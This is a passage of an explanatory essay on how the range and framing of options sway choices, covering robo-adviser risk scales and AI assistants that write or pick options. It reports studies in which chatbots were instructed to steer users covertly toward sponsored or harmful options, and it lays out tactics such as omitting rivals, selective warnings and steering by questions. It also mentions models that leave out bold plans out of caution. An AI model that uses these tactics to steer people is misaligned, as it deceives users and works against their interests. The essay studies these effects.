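4. The client sees her level, often with the neighbouring ones or a slider that lets her change it.

Suppose there are five questions worth one to five points each and nine risk levels. The total *T* runs from 5 to 25, and the client's level is

$$1 + 8 \times \frac{T-5}{20}$$

rounded to the nearest whole number. A client who gives the middle answer to every question scores 15 and gets level 5. If the firm's levels run from 0% to 80% in shares, level 5 means 40%. If they run from 20% to 100%, it means 60%. The client's answers and the number on her screen are the same in both cases, but the second portfolio would lose half as much again if only shares fell. A robo-adviser of this kind automatically does what Wernerfelt's traveller did with gloves, by matching a person's rank to whatever range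 the seller has set. Her error if the range is skewed is therefore the one worked out earlier for the savings adviser.

The questions could also pull clients toward the middle, because each offers a range of five answers from "very cautious" to "very bold." A cautious client whose honest answers would each earn two points scores 10 and gets level 3. If she moves up to the middle answer on three of the five questions, she scores 13 and gets level 4. A bold client who moves down to the middle answer on three questions goes from level 7 to level 6. On either scale, their portfolios end up 20 points apart instead of 40. This is a realistic worry because, in Beauchamp and colleagues' study of choices between lotteries, moving the middle of the list changed people's apparent tolerance for risk.

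The risk levels shown at the last step can reinforce a recommendation or undermine it. A client at level 5 who sees levels 4, 5 and 6 has the recommended portfolio in the middle, so the compromise effect favors it. A client at level 1 has no safer level to see, so if the screen shows her levels 1, 2 and 3, the effect favors a riskier portfolio than the firm thinks suits her. Similarly, a client at level 9 who sees 7, 8 and 9 is drawn toward a safer one. If this argument is right, the clients who most need an unusual portfolio are the most likely to choose a different one because of the layout. A firm could test this by showing clients at the ends of the scale only their own level and recording how many still changed it.

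The number and names of risk levels may also affect choices. The Italian menus suggest that adding a line in the cautious half makes a cautious line more popular, and the experiments on set size described earlier found that people choose more extreme options from larger sets. Robo-advisers with ten levels might therefore see more clients near the ends than those with three. Labels are less precise than they sound. The Italian regulator's "low risk" category allowed an expected loss of up to 30% in a year, and "balanced" meant between 30% and 50%. How a firm shows returns can matter as much as the range of options. In an experiment that Mitchell and Utkus describe, savers shown one-year returns put 63% of their money in shares, while those shown 30-year returns put in 81%.

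### What the suitability rules cover

Financial regulators require firms to learn about clients before recommending investments, but the rules mostly cover the questions firms ask and whether the portfolio suits the client.

In the United States, most robo-advisers are registered investment advisers and owe their clients a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act in their best interest. In 2017 guidance, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked robo-advisers to consider whether their questionnaires are clear and collect enough information, and how to handle contradictory answers. The staff also suggested that when clients choose a portfolio other than the recommended one, robo-advisers explain why the recommended one may fit better. Brokers come under a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation serves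 the customer.

The European Union's main investment law, MiFID II, requires firms that give advice to ask about a client's knowledge and experience, financial situation, ability to bear losses, goals and tolerance for risk. The detailed rules require questionnaires to be understandable and risk-profiling tools to be fit for purpose, and a firm that uses an automated system remains just as responsible. The EU also requires many retail investment products to carry a risk number from 1 to 7, calculated by a set method. A firm can't change the ends of that scale, but it can choose which products a client sees.

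The United Kingdom kept similar suitability rules after leaving the EU. In 2023 it added the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under the regulator's guidance, a firm that exploits customers' behavioural biases to sell a product fails to act in good faith. Of these rules, the Consumer Duty comes closest to covering range framing. A firm that added a very risky level just to make a profitable one look moderate could breach the Duty even if it complied with every rule about questionnaires.

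None of these rules sets how many risk levels a robo-adviser has or how much each level holds in shares. Checking only the questionnaire would therefore miss that level 5 means 40% in shares at one firm and 60% at another.

### What carries over to AI assistants

Someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a savings plan may get no questionnaire, risk score or fixed list of levels. The model can write new cautious, moderate and bold portfolios for each person, and may give different ones if the same person asks again. Whether suitability rules apply depends largely on whether the law treats the answer as personal advice from a firm. That is easier to determine for a fund company's chatbot than for a general-purpose one.

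The evidence on savers applies best to AI assistants when the options they offer are portfolios. An auditor could ask an assistant for three portfolios a thousand times, record the percentage in shares in each, and compare the range offered with the range that suits the person described. The auditor could then calculate how far the middle portfolio is from a suitable one, as for the robo-adviser.

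Most requests to assistants have no such scale. If someone asks for three ways to tell her manager that she wants a raise, no percentage measures how bold each one is, or whether the boldest was as bold as it reasonably could be. People might agree on the order of the messages but not on the distances between them, and the size of the error depends on those distances. An auditor would need human judges to rate the options, and could then check only whether the range looks skewed to those judges.

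The 1/n strategy applies less well to an AI assistant's drafts than the compromise effect does, because a person can split her savings equally among three funds but usually sends her manager only one message. The nearest equivalent is asking the assistant to combine all three drafts. If two of them are cautious, the combined message will probably be cautious too, just as an equal split among two bond funds and one share fund puts most of the money in bonds.

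## What happens when an AI assistant writes the three options?

Suppose a small firm asks an AI assistant how to move its customer database off an ageing system. A pension menu has a sponsor and a robo-adviser has fixed risk levels, but here the assistant itself decides where the range begins and ends. Six plans would be reasonable:

| Plan | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Patches the old system and keeps using it |
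| 2 | Moves the old system, unchanged, to a rented server |
| 3 | Moves to a new system one department at a time, over a year |
| 4 | Runs the old and new systems side by side for a month, then switches |
| 5 | Switches overnight and keeps a copy of the old system as a fallback |
| 6 | Replaces everything in one weekend, with no fallback |

Plans further down the table get rid of the old system sooner but carry a greater risk of losing records or a week's business. The assistant replies with three of these plans. Plan 3 is the boldest option if the assistant shows plans 1 to 3, the middle option if it shows plans 2 to 4, and the most cautious if it shows plans 3 to 5.

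A firm with an average appetite for risk belongs somewhere between plans 3 and 4. If it always takes the middle option, it ends up with plan 2, 3 or 4, depending on which three plans it is shown. Suppose half of the firms choosing between plans 2 and 3 take plan 3 when it is the boldest option. If the effect is as large here as in hypothetical shopping choices, 60% to 70% would take it when it is the middle option.

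That figure is a guess, because no published experiment appears to have varied the range of options written by an AI model. Researchers could test this with sliding sets like those in the calculator study, by having a model write all six plans and keeping the wording of plan 3 fixed.

The closest study is *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), in which people weighing two options of their own talked to AI-generated versions of their future selves. When the system added a third option, people became more than seven times as likely to consider something outside their original pair, so people do take AI-written options seriously. But the study didn't vary the range of options, so it can't separate the appeal of the new option from the effect of its position. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) comes closer to creating a deliberate middle option by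 prompting a model to read two answers to a moral dilemma and write a third that keeps at least one core aim of each.

### What the assistant controls

The assistant decides more than the ends of the range. The table lists seven of its decisions, with a way to use each to favour plan 3.

| What the assistant decides | How it could favour plan 3 |
|---|---|
| Ends | Show plans 2 to 4, so that plan 3 is in the middle |
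| Spacing | Show plans 1, 3 and 6, so that both alternatives look drastic |
| Labels | Call plan 3 "balanced" and plan 4 "aggressive" |
| Omissions | Leave out plan 4, the closest rival, or the cost of running two systems for a year |
| Order | Put plan 3 first |
| Detail | Give plan 3 a paragraph and the others a line each |
| Recommended mark | Print "recommended" beside plan 3 |

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) names several of these, including selective information, along with decoys and first suggestions that anchor a user's thinking. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure any of them.

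There is some evidence that labels affect choice. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot described one of several options as the status quo. People chose that option more often in some scenarios, but not when choosing an investment portfolio, where the original study had also found only a marginal effect. In the database example, the status quo is plan 1, so an assistant could make patching more attractive just by calling it "what you do now", though the mixed results suggest that this label would have no effect on some decisions.

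The best evidence on order and detail comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of real Kindle titles, and told them they would receive it. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

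| What people used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without people noticing | 40.7% |

Random choice would give 20%, so putting the sponsored books first in the chat did little, and the difference from the search page was not significant. Persuasion had a very large effect, and the "Sponsored" label did not reduce it significantly.

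The models did this largely by underselling the alternatives. They added caveats or warnings to the other books 55 percentage points more often than to the sponsored ones, and wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the gap in warnings was wider, or when the model described the other books more flatly relative to the sponsored ones. Superlatives had no measurable link with people's choices, probably because nearly every sponsored description contained them. These findings are correlations, since each model chose its own tactics in response to the person it was talking to.

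If firms choose databases the way people choose books, an assistant steering a firm toward plan 3 would do best to mention one concern about plan 2 and one about plan 4, and say no more about either. Both concerns could be true, so the firm would have no false statement to object to, and it would see plan 3 as the only one without a serious drawback.

### Assistants with instructions to steer

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) is an early predecessor of Salvi and colleagues' work. People discussed two books with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and then made a hypothetical purchase. The researchers instructed the assistant to favour one book, and varied which one. They estimated that about 36% of people would have chosen differently if the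 assistant had favoured the other book. About 39% did not notice the steering, and those who did were still more likely to choose the favoured book. The study is now mostly of historical interest, because later experiments use newer models, more people and real stakes.

In a trial reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem came with four options, one that suited the person described and three that were harmful in different ways. For the purchases, the harmful options were a product with the marks of an online scam, an over-budget product with needless features, and a product with a low price but a costly subscription.

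People rated the four options, talked to an agent running on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The manipulative agent had a hidden target among the harmful options. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the person moved to that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best one. It also had the person's scores on a personality test.

In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the manipulative agent, compared with 28% with a neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42% and 13%. A second manipulative agent, which was also given a list of tactics from the psychological literature, was no more effective. Most people thought the manipulative agents were helpful. All the choices were hypothetical, though.

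Everyone saw the same four options in a random order, so the whole effect came from the conversation. A fair range of options is therefore not enough to make the advice fair. A firm could see all six database plans, fairly spaced and in a neutral order, and still choose the wrong one if the assistant then discussed them with a hidden aim.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, chose a problem with a correct answer. Participants saved part of a fixed income in an index fund and then picked one of two providers whose funds tracked the same index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage at the end. Suppose provider A charges $1 per purchase and 2% at the end, and provider B charges $2 and 1%. A person who invests *x* dollars each time does better with A if

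$$(x-1)(0.98) > (x-2)(0.99)$$

which holds whenever *x* is below $100. Someone investing $50 should take A and someone investing $200 should take B, however the index performs. This is easy to check with a formula and hard to see at a glance.

A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini raised the share of people choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when researchers instructed it to promote that provider, and lowered it by 29.3 points when they instructed it to promote the worse one. The chatbot was about as influential when people believed it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human advisers who earned a commission also moved people toward the provider they were promoting, but the bank's chatbot moved 9.9 points more people toward the better provider and 13.6 points more toward the worse one. A smaller exploratory group of professional advisers came closer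 to the chatbot's influence but didn't match it.

With only two providers there is no middle option, so the result doesn't test range framing. But an assistant that argues for one option can move 25 to 30 people in 100, and sometimes more, which is a bigger shift than the compromise effect usually produces. A composer who wants the firm to take plan 3 would probably get further by arguing for it than by changing the options at either end. Doing both might work better still, or the two effects might overlap, because a skilful argument works partly by making the alternatives look extreme. The experiments can't show which is true, because they held the options fixed or drew them from a catalogue.

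### Questions that narrow the range

An assistant can narrow the range by asking a question before it shows any options. If it asks whether the firm wants to get rid of the old system this year, and the firm says yes, the three plans that follow will all be bold.

*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an assistant that asks questions to help a user choose an item. Each question splits the remaining items into groups. The user doesn't know the items in advance and learns only the average value of each group. She chooses the group with the highest average, and the process repeats until one item remains. The assistant knows what each item earns its owner but not what each is worth to the user.

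Suppose the six plans would be worth this much to the firm, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the firm | 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

An assistant might ask whether the firm prefers a cautious plan (1 to 3) or a bold one (4 to 6). The cautious plans average 5.7 and the bold ones 4.3, so the firm says cautious. The assistant then asks whether it wants plan 3 or one of the other two cautious plans. The firm compares 9 for plan 3 with an average of 4 for the others and takes plan 3, its best option.

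Suppose the assistant's owner earns most from plan 5. The assistant asks, "Do you want plan 5, or something else?" Plan 5 is worth 6 to the firm, and the other five plans average 4.8, so the firm takes plan 5. It never finds out that plan 3 was worth 9. In both conversations, the assistant asks only honest questions and the firm gives the sensible answer every time.

In this model, the assistant can only lead the firm to a plan worth at least 5, the average value of all six plans. It could get the firm to take plan 2, 3, 4 or 5, but no series of questions would make the firm take plan 1 or plan 6.

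A real assistant wouldn't know the firm's values, so it couldn't be sure offering plan 5 first would work. Banchio and colleagues show that in the worst case any fixed order of offers can earn the owner only a tiny fraction of what an all-knowing assistant would earn. Choosing the first item at random, with better odds for the more profitable ones, guarantees at least 1/(*n* − 1) of that amount for *n* items, or a fifth for six plans. In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first, which persuades some customers and leads others to ignore him.

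The paper is presented as a theoretical exercise, and its users are simpler than people. They can judge the average value of a vague group such as "something else" without effort, which few firms could do with database plans. They also have no aversion to extremes, so steering by questions works separately from the compromise effect, and an assistant could use one after the other. The firm that says it wants to be rid of the old system this year has narrowed its choice to the bold half of the range, and might then take plan 5 because it lies between plans 4 and 6.

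### Tilt without intent

An assistant could offer a skewed range without anyone intending it, in at least two plausible ways. Both are conjecture, because nobody seems to have measured where the ranges in assistants' answers begin and end.

One possibility is that the model uses a stock template, habitually answering open questions with a safe, a balanced and an ambitious option. Which plan ends up in the middle then depends on where the model starts. If it starts with the plan it would recommend and adds a safer and a bolder version, the middle plan is its best guess, and a firm that takes it gets decent advice. If it starts with whatever the user mentioned, the middle plan depends on how the user phrased the question. A firm that asks how to keep its old database going a little longer, for example, might get plans 1 to 3, with plan 2 in the middle. The firm couldn't tell from the options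 which starting point the model had used.

The other is caution. Developers train models to avoid advice that could do damage, such as replacing a customer database in one weekend. Suppose the model leaves out plans 5 and 6, so the range runs from plan 1 to plan 4. This is the savings adviser's error in reverse. If the steps between plans are equal, a firm of average boldness that matches its rank to this range ends up one plan too cautious, and the boldest firm ends up two plans too cautious. The most cautious firm still picks the right plan.

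Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, is instructed to list an option it recommends first and add "(Recommended)" to its label, according to an unofficial copy of its instructions on the code-browsing site uithub. Builder Methods' *Clarifying Questions (AskUserQuestion tool) in Claude Code*, a tutorial, describes the resulting multiple-choice questions, which include an explanation under each option. A firm that planned its migration with this tool could therefore see one plan both listed first and labelled as recommended, so position and label would favour the same plan.

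Researchers have measured unintended tilt in other kinds of AI output, and the closest case is shopping. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, some used ChatGPT or Gemini, and some used a version of ChatGPT instructed to push more expensive products. People with an assistant spent more, and those with the pushy version spent the most, over €1 more on average. The products they bought had no better user ratings. People with an assistant spent more partly because they saw different products. Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers, while the assistants leaned toward established brands, which often cost more. The ordinary assistants shifted the range of options this way without any instruction to raise spending, though the researchers didn't test whether buyers then chose from the middle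 of that range.

Similarly, ARF, an advertising research body, found that models asked for the "best" product tend to name the same few familiar brands. Amplifying, a small independent site, studied one coding assistant's choice of tools and found that the assistant mentioned Redux, a tool for building web applications, 23 times but never as its first choice. Amplifying notes that it can't tell whether the assistant favours tools because they are good or because they were common in its training data. The same doubt would apply if an assistant kept recommending plan 4.

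An AI assistant can also slant its descriptions of the options. In a study at the University of California San Diego, models changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of the summaries they wrote. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 84% of people who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the original reviews. There were only 70 readers, and the gap is an upper estimate because the researchers picked the examples with the most extreme changes. The models were also older and mostly small. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) reports that AI tools changed the positions expressed in social media posts while editing them, even when instructed not to.

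Such tilt is hard to remove. Sabour and colleagues instructed their neutral agent to serve the user, yet people still moved to a harmful option in 28% of the financial cases. Some may have changed their minds for their own reasons, but the researchers also suspect biases in the model.

### What differs from a shop

A shop shows every customer the same options, so if it stocks only plans 3 to 5, a customer who knows the trade, a journalist or a competitor can point out what is missing. An assistant writes a new set of options for each user and may write a different one tomorrow. Two firms that ask the same question have to compare answers to find out whether they saw the same range, and an outsider can learn almost nothing from a single answer about whether the assistant usually leaves out the cautious plans or did so once.

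The firm also can't see the options the assistant left out. Banchio and colleagues work out when an assistant earns more by hiding items. If users take what they see at face value and have no better alternative elsewhere, the assistant earns most by showing only the most profitable item. If users can tell how good the hidden items are on average, and leave when that average beats everything shown, the assistant never earns more by hiding items. A firm with its own database engineer is closer to the second case, while a firm with no technical staff, which is more likely to need the advice, is closer to the first.

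The third difference is that an assistant may know a good deal about the person asking. Werner and colleagues point out that advertisements and ranked lists rely on past data, while a chatbot can ask about a customer's needs and use the answers immediately. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, the persuasive models tailored descriptions to the reader 65 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for other books, and this was the only promotional tactic clearly linked to success. If the firm has mentioned that it once lost a week's orders, an assistant steering toward plan 3 could link plan 4 to the fear of another such loss.

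An assistant that tailors its options honestly uses the same knowledge. If the firm takes orders seven days a week, a good assistant should leave out plan 6, and the shorter range is better for that firm. But the firm can't tell an assistant that dropped plan 6 for this reason from one that never shows bold plans.

Unlike a shopper, who can't ask for a product that isn't there, the firm can ask for a bolder plan than plan 3, and the assistant will probably write it in seconds. But the firm has to suspect that something is missing, and the same assistant decides how bold the new plan is and how many warnings come with it.

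## Does an AI model that chooses for the user also favour the middle?

The firm with the ageing database could tell the assistant to pick one plan instead of presenting three. Some shoppers already do something similar. Amazon's Buy for Me service buys products from other companies' websites when a customer asks, and Meta's Muse can make purchases with the user's approval. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes both and cites Adobe's figure that traffic from generative AI tools to US retail websites was 693% higher in the 2025 holiday season than a year earlier, though from a low base.

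Letting an AI model choose could protect people from context effects. Suppose a top, a middle and a basic coffee machine are worth 10, 8 and 5 points to a buyer after subtracting the price. A shop sells only the top and basic machines, and she picks the top one. An AI assistant then finds the middle machine elsewhere and shows her the two that suit her best, the top and the middle. Next to a machine that is nearly as good, the top one's high price stands out, so she buys the middle one and gets 2 points less value, even though the assistant ranked the machines correctly. In Guo and colleagues' economic model, an agent that chose for her would avoid this mistake. But they assume that the agent always finds the best product, and real AI models may not.

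Researchers and companies also use models in place of human subjects, for example to see how people might react to a set of options before showing it to anyone. The results will be misleading if models choose the middle option more or less often than people do.

### Recruiters and digital twins

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, people and models chose among four answers to a moral dilemma: two opposing ones, a compromise between them, and one that reframed the problem. People and most models chose the compromise most often, and some commercial models chose it about half the time. This shows a preference for compromises, but everyone saw the same four options, so the study doesn't test whether changing the options shifts choice toward the middle.

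Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, changed the set of options given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they told to act as recruiters for six kinds of job. For a nursing post, one candidate had 3 years' experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and the other had 6 and 3. They told the models that both skills mattered equally. They tested the candidates in every order, because models often favour an option because of its place in the list.

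Adding a third candidate clearly worse than one of the two, such as one with 2 and 5 years, made the models choose that better candidate more often. This attraction effect appeared for every job, though GPT-4 showed it for mechanical engineers only after the researchers changed the added candidate. The effect persisted when the researchers warned the models against it in the prompt.

Valkanova and Yordanov also found strong signs of a compromise effect in GPT-4, and weaker ones in GPT-3.5. For example, when the choice is between a candidate with 3 and 6 years and one with 6 and 3, adding a third with 1 and 8 puts the first in the middle, and GPT-4 then chose that candidate more often. All three have nine years in total, so the added candidate gives no reason to change the ranking of the other two. A preference for balanced candidates can't explain the gain either, since 3 and 6 is exactly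 as uneven as 6 and 3. But Valkanova and Yordanov noticed the pattern while mapping the effects of many added candidates and didn't test it separately, and both models are now years out of date.

A later and more direct test found the opposite. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested *digital twins*, models set up to imitate particular people. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions and told it to respond as that person would, allowing for human biases. In one study, 501 people and their twins each made three choices among printers, televisions or phone plans. One choice had only two options, another included a clearly worse option, and the third included an extra option that made one of the others the middle option. The researchers wrote new product descriptions so that the model couldn't have seen them in training.

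The table shows the results alongside those from a study of *default effects*, in which people tend to keep the option they get if they do nothing.

| Effect | Material | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction | New | Target gained | No significant change |
| Compromise | New | No significant change | Target lost |
| Default, green energy | Adapted from a published study | Large effect | No significant effect |
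| Default, organ donation | Exact wording of a famous study | No significant effect | Large effect |

Peng and colleagues attribute the missing attraction and compromise effects to "hyper-rationality". The twins' reversed compromise effect is at least compatible with rational choice. The researchers measured how often each group chose the target, which is closer to raw share than to relative share, so the added extreme may have drawn buyers away from the target. The twins also chose the target much more often than people did in all three kinds of choice, so it was already their favourite. In Evangelidis's experiments with people, favourites gained little from being in the middle.

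The use of raw share may also explain why people showed no compromise effect overall, since the effect is usually weak by that measure. The people who took longest to choose did show the effect, which fits the evidence that time pressure weakens it.

### Similar choices for different reasons

The twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation, although their human counterparts didn't, and no significant effect for green energy, although people did. Peng and colleagues think the famous organ donation experiment was probably in the model's training data and the model reproduced the published result. Other tests that reuse famous experiments may have the same problem, so a model that shows a compromise effect with Simonson and Tversky's cameras may also be repeating its training data.

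In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) looked for the cause of context effects using 140,000 product choices and 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each question offered a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a chef's knife. Some prompts framed the purchase as a pleasure, such as a treat after earning a reward, and others as practical. On average, models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the purchase was framed as a pleasure.

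People shift in the same direction because, according to the theory that Sun and colleagues tested, thinking of a purchase as a pleasure makes them care more about quality and less about price. To see whether this was true of models, the researchers varied the price and quality of the premium version and measured how strongly choices responded, which they could do for ten of the models. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both more concern for quality and less for price, 12% showed the reverse of both, and the rest showed one without the other. No people answered the same questions, so the comparison with humans relies on theory and earlier studies.

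Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, since a shopper who says she wants a treat has told the model something about her tastes. The treat prompts had the largest effect, raising premium choices by 248%. Paying with a gift card is much weaker evidence of what she wants, yet it still raised premium choices by 36%. Every choice was between two options, so the experiment did not directly test whether the model favours the middle.

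Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, varied the options given to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. In a preregistered experiment with 299,463 calls to the model, Jev sorted texts such as bank customers' questions into categories. The researchers compared the correct category with the most popular wrong one, then added other categories.

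They tested a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which says that adding an option should not change the odds between two others. It is stricter than the betweenness inequality because it rules out any change in relative share, not only a rise. Jev violated it with every kind of option they added. A typical shift would move two categories that started at 50/50 to between 55/45 and 63/37, depending on what was added. Repeating an identical request also changed the odds, but by less, to about 54/46. The shifts grew as the list got longer, and with 255 options the typical change was equivalent to going from 50/50 to 73/27.

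The pattern looked like the similarity effect. A new category that resembled the wrong answer took probability away from it, whereas an attraction effect would have made that answer more likely. The categories didn't lie along a spectrum, so none of them could be a compromise.

Rajput and colleagues also tested two other models, and the results suggest that the dependence on the list comes from reading the options together. The first model scored each category separately, and adding a category barely changed the relative shares of the existing ones. The second read the whole list in its prompt, and adding a category typically changed the odds between two existing ones by the equivalent of going from 50/50 to between 67/33 and 75/25. A chatbot that picks among savings plans also reads them together, so we should expect its choice to depend on the list even if it has no particular attraction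 to the middle.

Loss aversion and fear of criticism have no obvious counterpart in a model with nothing at stake, although a model could learn to imitate choices that people make for those reasons. A model with no information about the user's priorities might also choose the middle as a safe guess, as a person choosing for a stranger might. If so, including those priorities in the prompt should remove the preference for the middle. GPT-4 leaned toward the middle candidate even though its prompt specified how much each skill mattered, which counts against this explanation, at least for that model.

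### Order and sellers' claims

An agent's choice can also depend on where a product appears on the page. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark called ACES, in which shopping agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products in the top half of the page 77% of the time. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes experiments with AI agents in online shops. According to *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), changing prices, ratings, product order and persuasive text in those experiments led to large and predictable shifts in choice.

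Shuffling the order of options can hide an agent's preference for the first one. If an agent always takes the first of three savings plans, the cautious, moderate and bold plans each get 33% of its choices across the shuffled orders, as though it were indifferent between them. Researchers testing for the compromise effect therefore have to report the results for each order as well as the average.

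Buecheler and colleagues also measured how much sellers' claims influence agents. They showed models two matched pairs of headphones or coffee machines, added a sentence such as "Only a few left in stock" to one description, and raised that product's price in steps. If *S(g)* is the share of trials in which the model chooses the product when it costs a fraction *g* more, the value of the claim is

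$$\text{PE} = \inf\{g : S(g) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\}$$

or the smallest price increase at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time. They ran 113,472 trials with seven models. Six kinds of claim each won at least 95% of choices when the prices were equal, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. For $100 headphones, the model would stop favouring the product at $101.60 with the weakest of these claims and at $121.40 with the strongest. One of the more valuable changes added no information at all. It described one product by saying that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it, and the other by saying that 1 out of 10 returns it.

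The same method could measure the middle position's effect in dollars. An auditor could find the price of a moderate product at which an agent chooses it as often as a cheap one, then add an expensive product and find the new price. If the new price is $8 higher, being in the middle adds $8 to what the agent will pay. This would show a difference between two agents even if both chose the middle product nearly every time.

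### Larger models and longer reasoning

Neither larger size nor longer reasoning has reliably made models less sensitive to context. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the two largest of Alibaba's four Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones, but Google's largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as its smallest. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen model. Letting the Qwen models reason at length before answering did not reduce the effect, and increased it in two of them.

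Those results are about how a prompt frames the purchase, and a model could handle framing badly but still handle an option's position in a range well. Only Valkanova and Yordanov compared a weaker and a stronger model on the compromise effect itself, and GPT-4 showed it more clearly than GPT-3.5.

In Rajput and colleagues' experiment, changing the question worked better than either. When they asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each category, adding more categories hardly changed the odds. But Jev picked the correct category 8.7 percentage points less often than when it compared the categories directly. Judging options one at a time largely removes the influence of the other options, but it also removes comparisons that help a model find the right answer.

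### If the user delegates the choice

A user who delegates avoids her own pull toward the middle, but not the model's sensitivity to the list, its order and the sellers' wording. She may also never see the other options, which makes a skewed range harder to notice. The database firm could reduce this risk by setting its limits, such as no more than a day offline and no lost orders, before the assistant looks at any plans. The assistant could then check each plan separately and compare only those that pass. Repeating the comparison with the plans in a different order would show whether the choice depends on their order.

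Staying involved can also lead to worse results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played three-person trading games with an AI that advised them, commented on their proposals or traded for them. Groups earned significantly more only when they could let the AI trade for them, but just 19% of people preferred that option, while 44% preferred the adviser. People with an adviser or a commentator often changed or ignored good suggestions. However, each player's chips had a fixed value, so the AI had a precise goal. Someone choosing a savings plan may not have told the assistant everything that matters to her, and she can do so partly by correcting its suggestion.

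### If a designer tests menus on simulated users

A designer who tested a third option on Peng and colleagues' twins would have concluded that it reduced the target's share, but it hardly changed how often real people chose the target. The twins correctly predicted their human counterparts' choices 55% of the time on the three-option compromise sets, compared with 33% for guessing. That accuracy doesn't guarantee that the twins' shares will change in the same way as real people's, as a menu test requires.

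The twins' answers were also too similar to one another, varying less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes across 19 studies. If 30% of real customers would take the cautious plan, 45% the moderate one and 25% the bold one, simulated customers might nearly all take the moderate plan, and the designer could mistake this for a strong compromise effect. Detailed personal data barely improved average accuracy, which was 0.748 with a person's full answers and 0.746 with only basic facts such as age, income and education. Random answers scored 0.629. Using GPT-5, DeepSeek or Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-4.1 did not improve the overall results.

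Simulated users may still help a designer find confusing wording or discard obviously poor menus. To estimate how people will divide among three plans, she needs to either test the menu on real people or fit a statistical model to real people's choices. One such model, *DeepHalo*, can represent context effects explicitly. Before relying on simulated users for anything more, she could test them on a menu that real customers have already used and whose results were never published, so the model can't have learned the answer in training.

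## Should an assistant arrange the range so that people pick safer plans?

An assistant that writes savings plans could use the compromise effect to protect people. Suppose a client is deciding between plans with 40% and 60% in shares, and the assistant has reason to think 40% suits her better. The assistant could add a third plan that keeps everything in an account paying no interest, so that the 40% plan is in the middle. If the effect were as large as it is in hypothetical choices between products, 10 to 20 more of every 100 clients like her would choose the 40% plan over the 60% plan.

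The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend this kind of influence and call it *libertarian paternalism*. It is paternalistic because it tries to make people better off, and libertarian because it leaves them free to choose something else. One of their examples is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take the food they see first. The director has to put the food in some order, so she may as well put the fruit before the cake.

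### The argument from the cafeteria

The argument that an assistant should arrange the range to favor safer plans has four premises: the assistant has to show some range, every range influences the choice, people take too much risk in some settings, and people can still choose any option whatever range they see.

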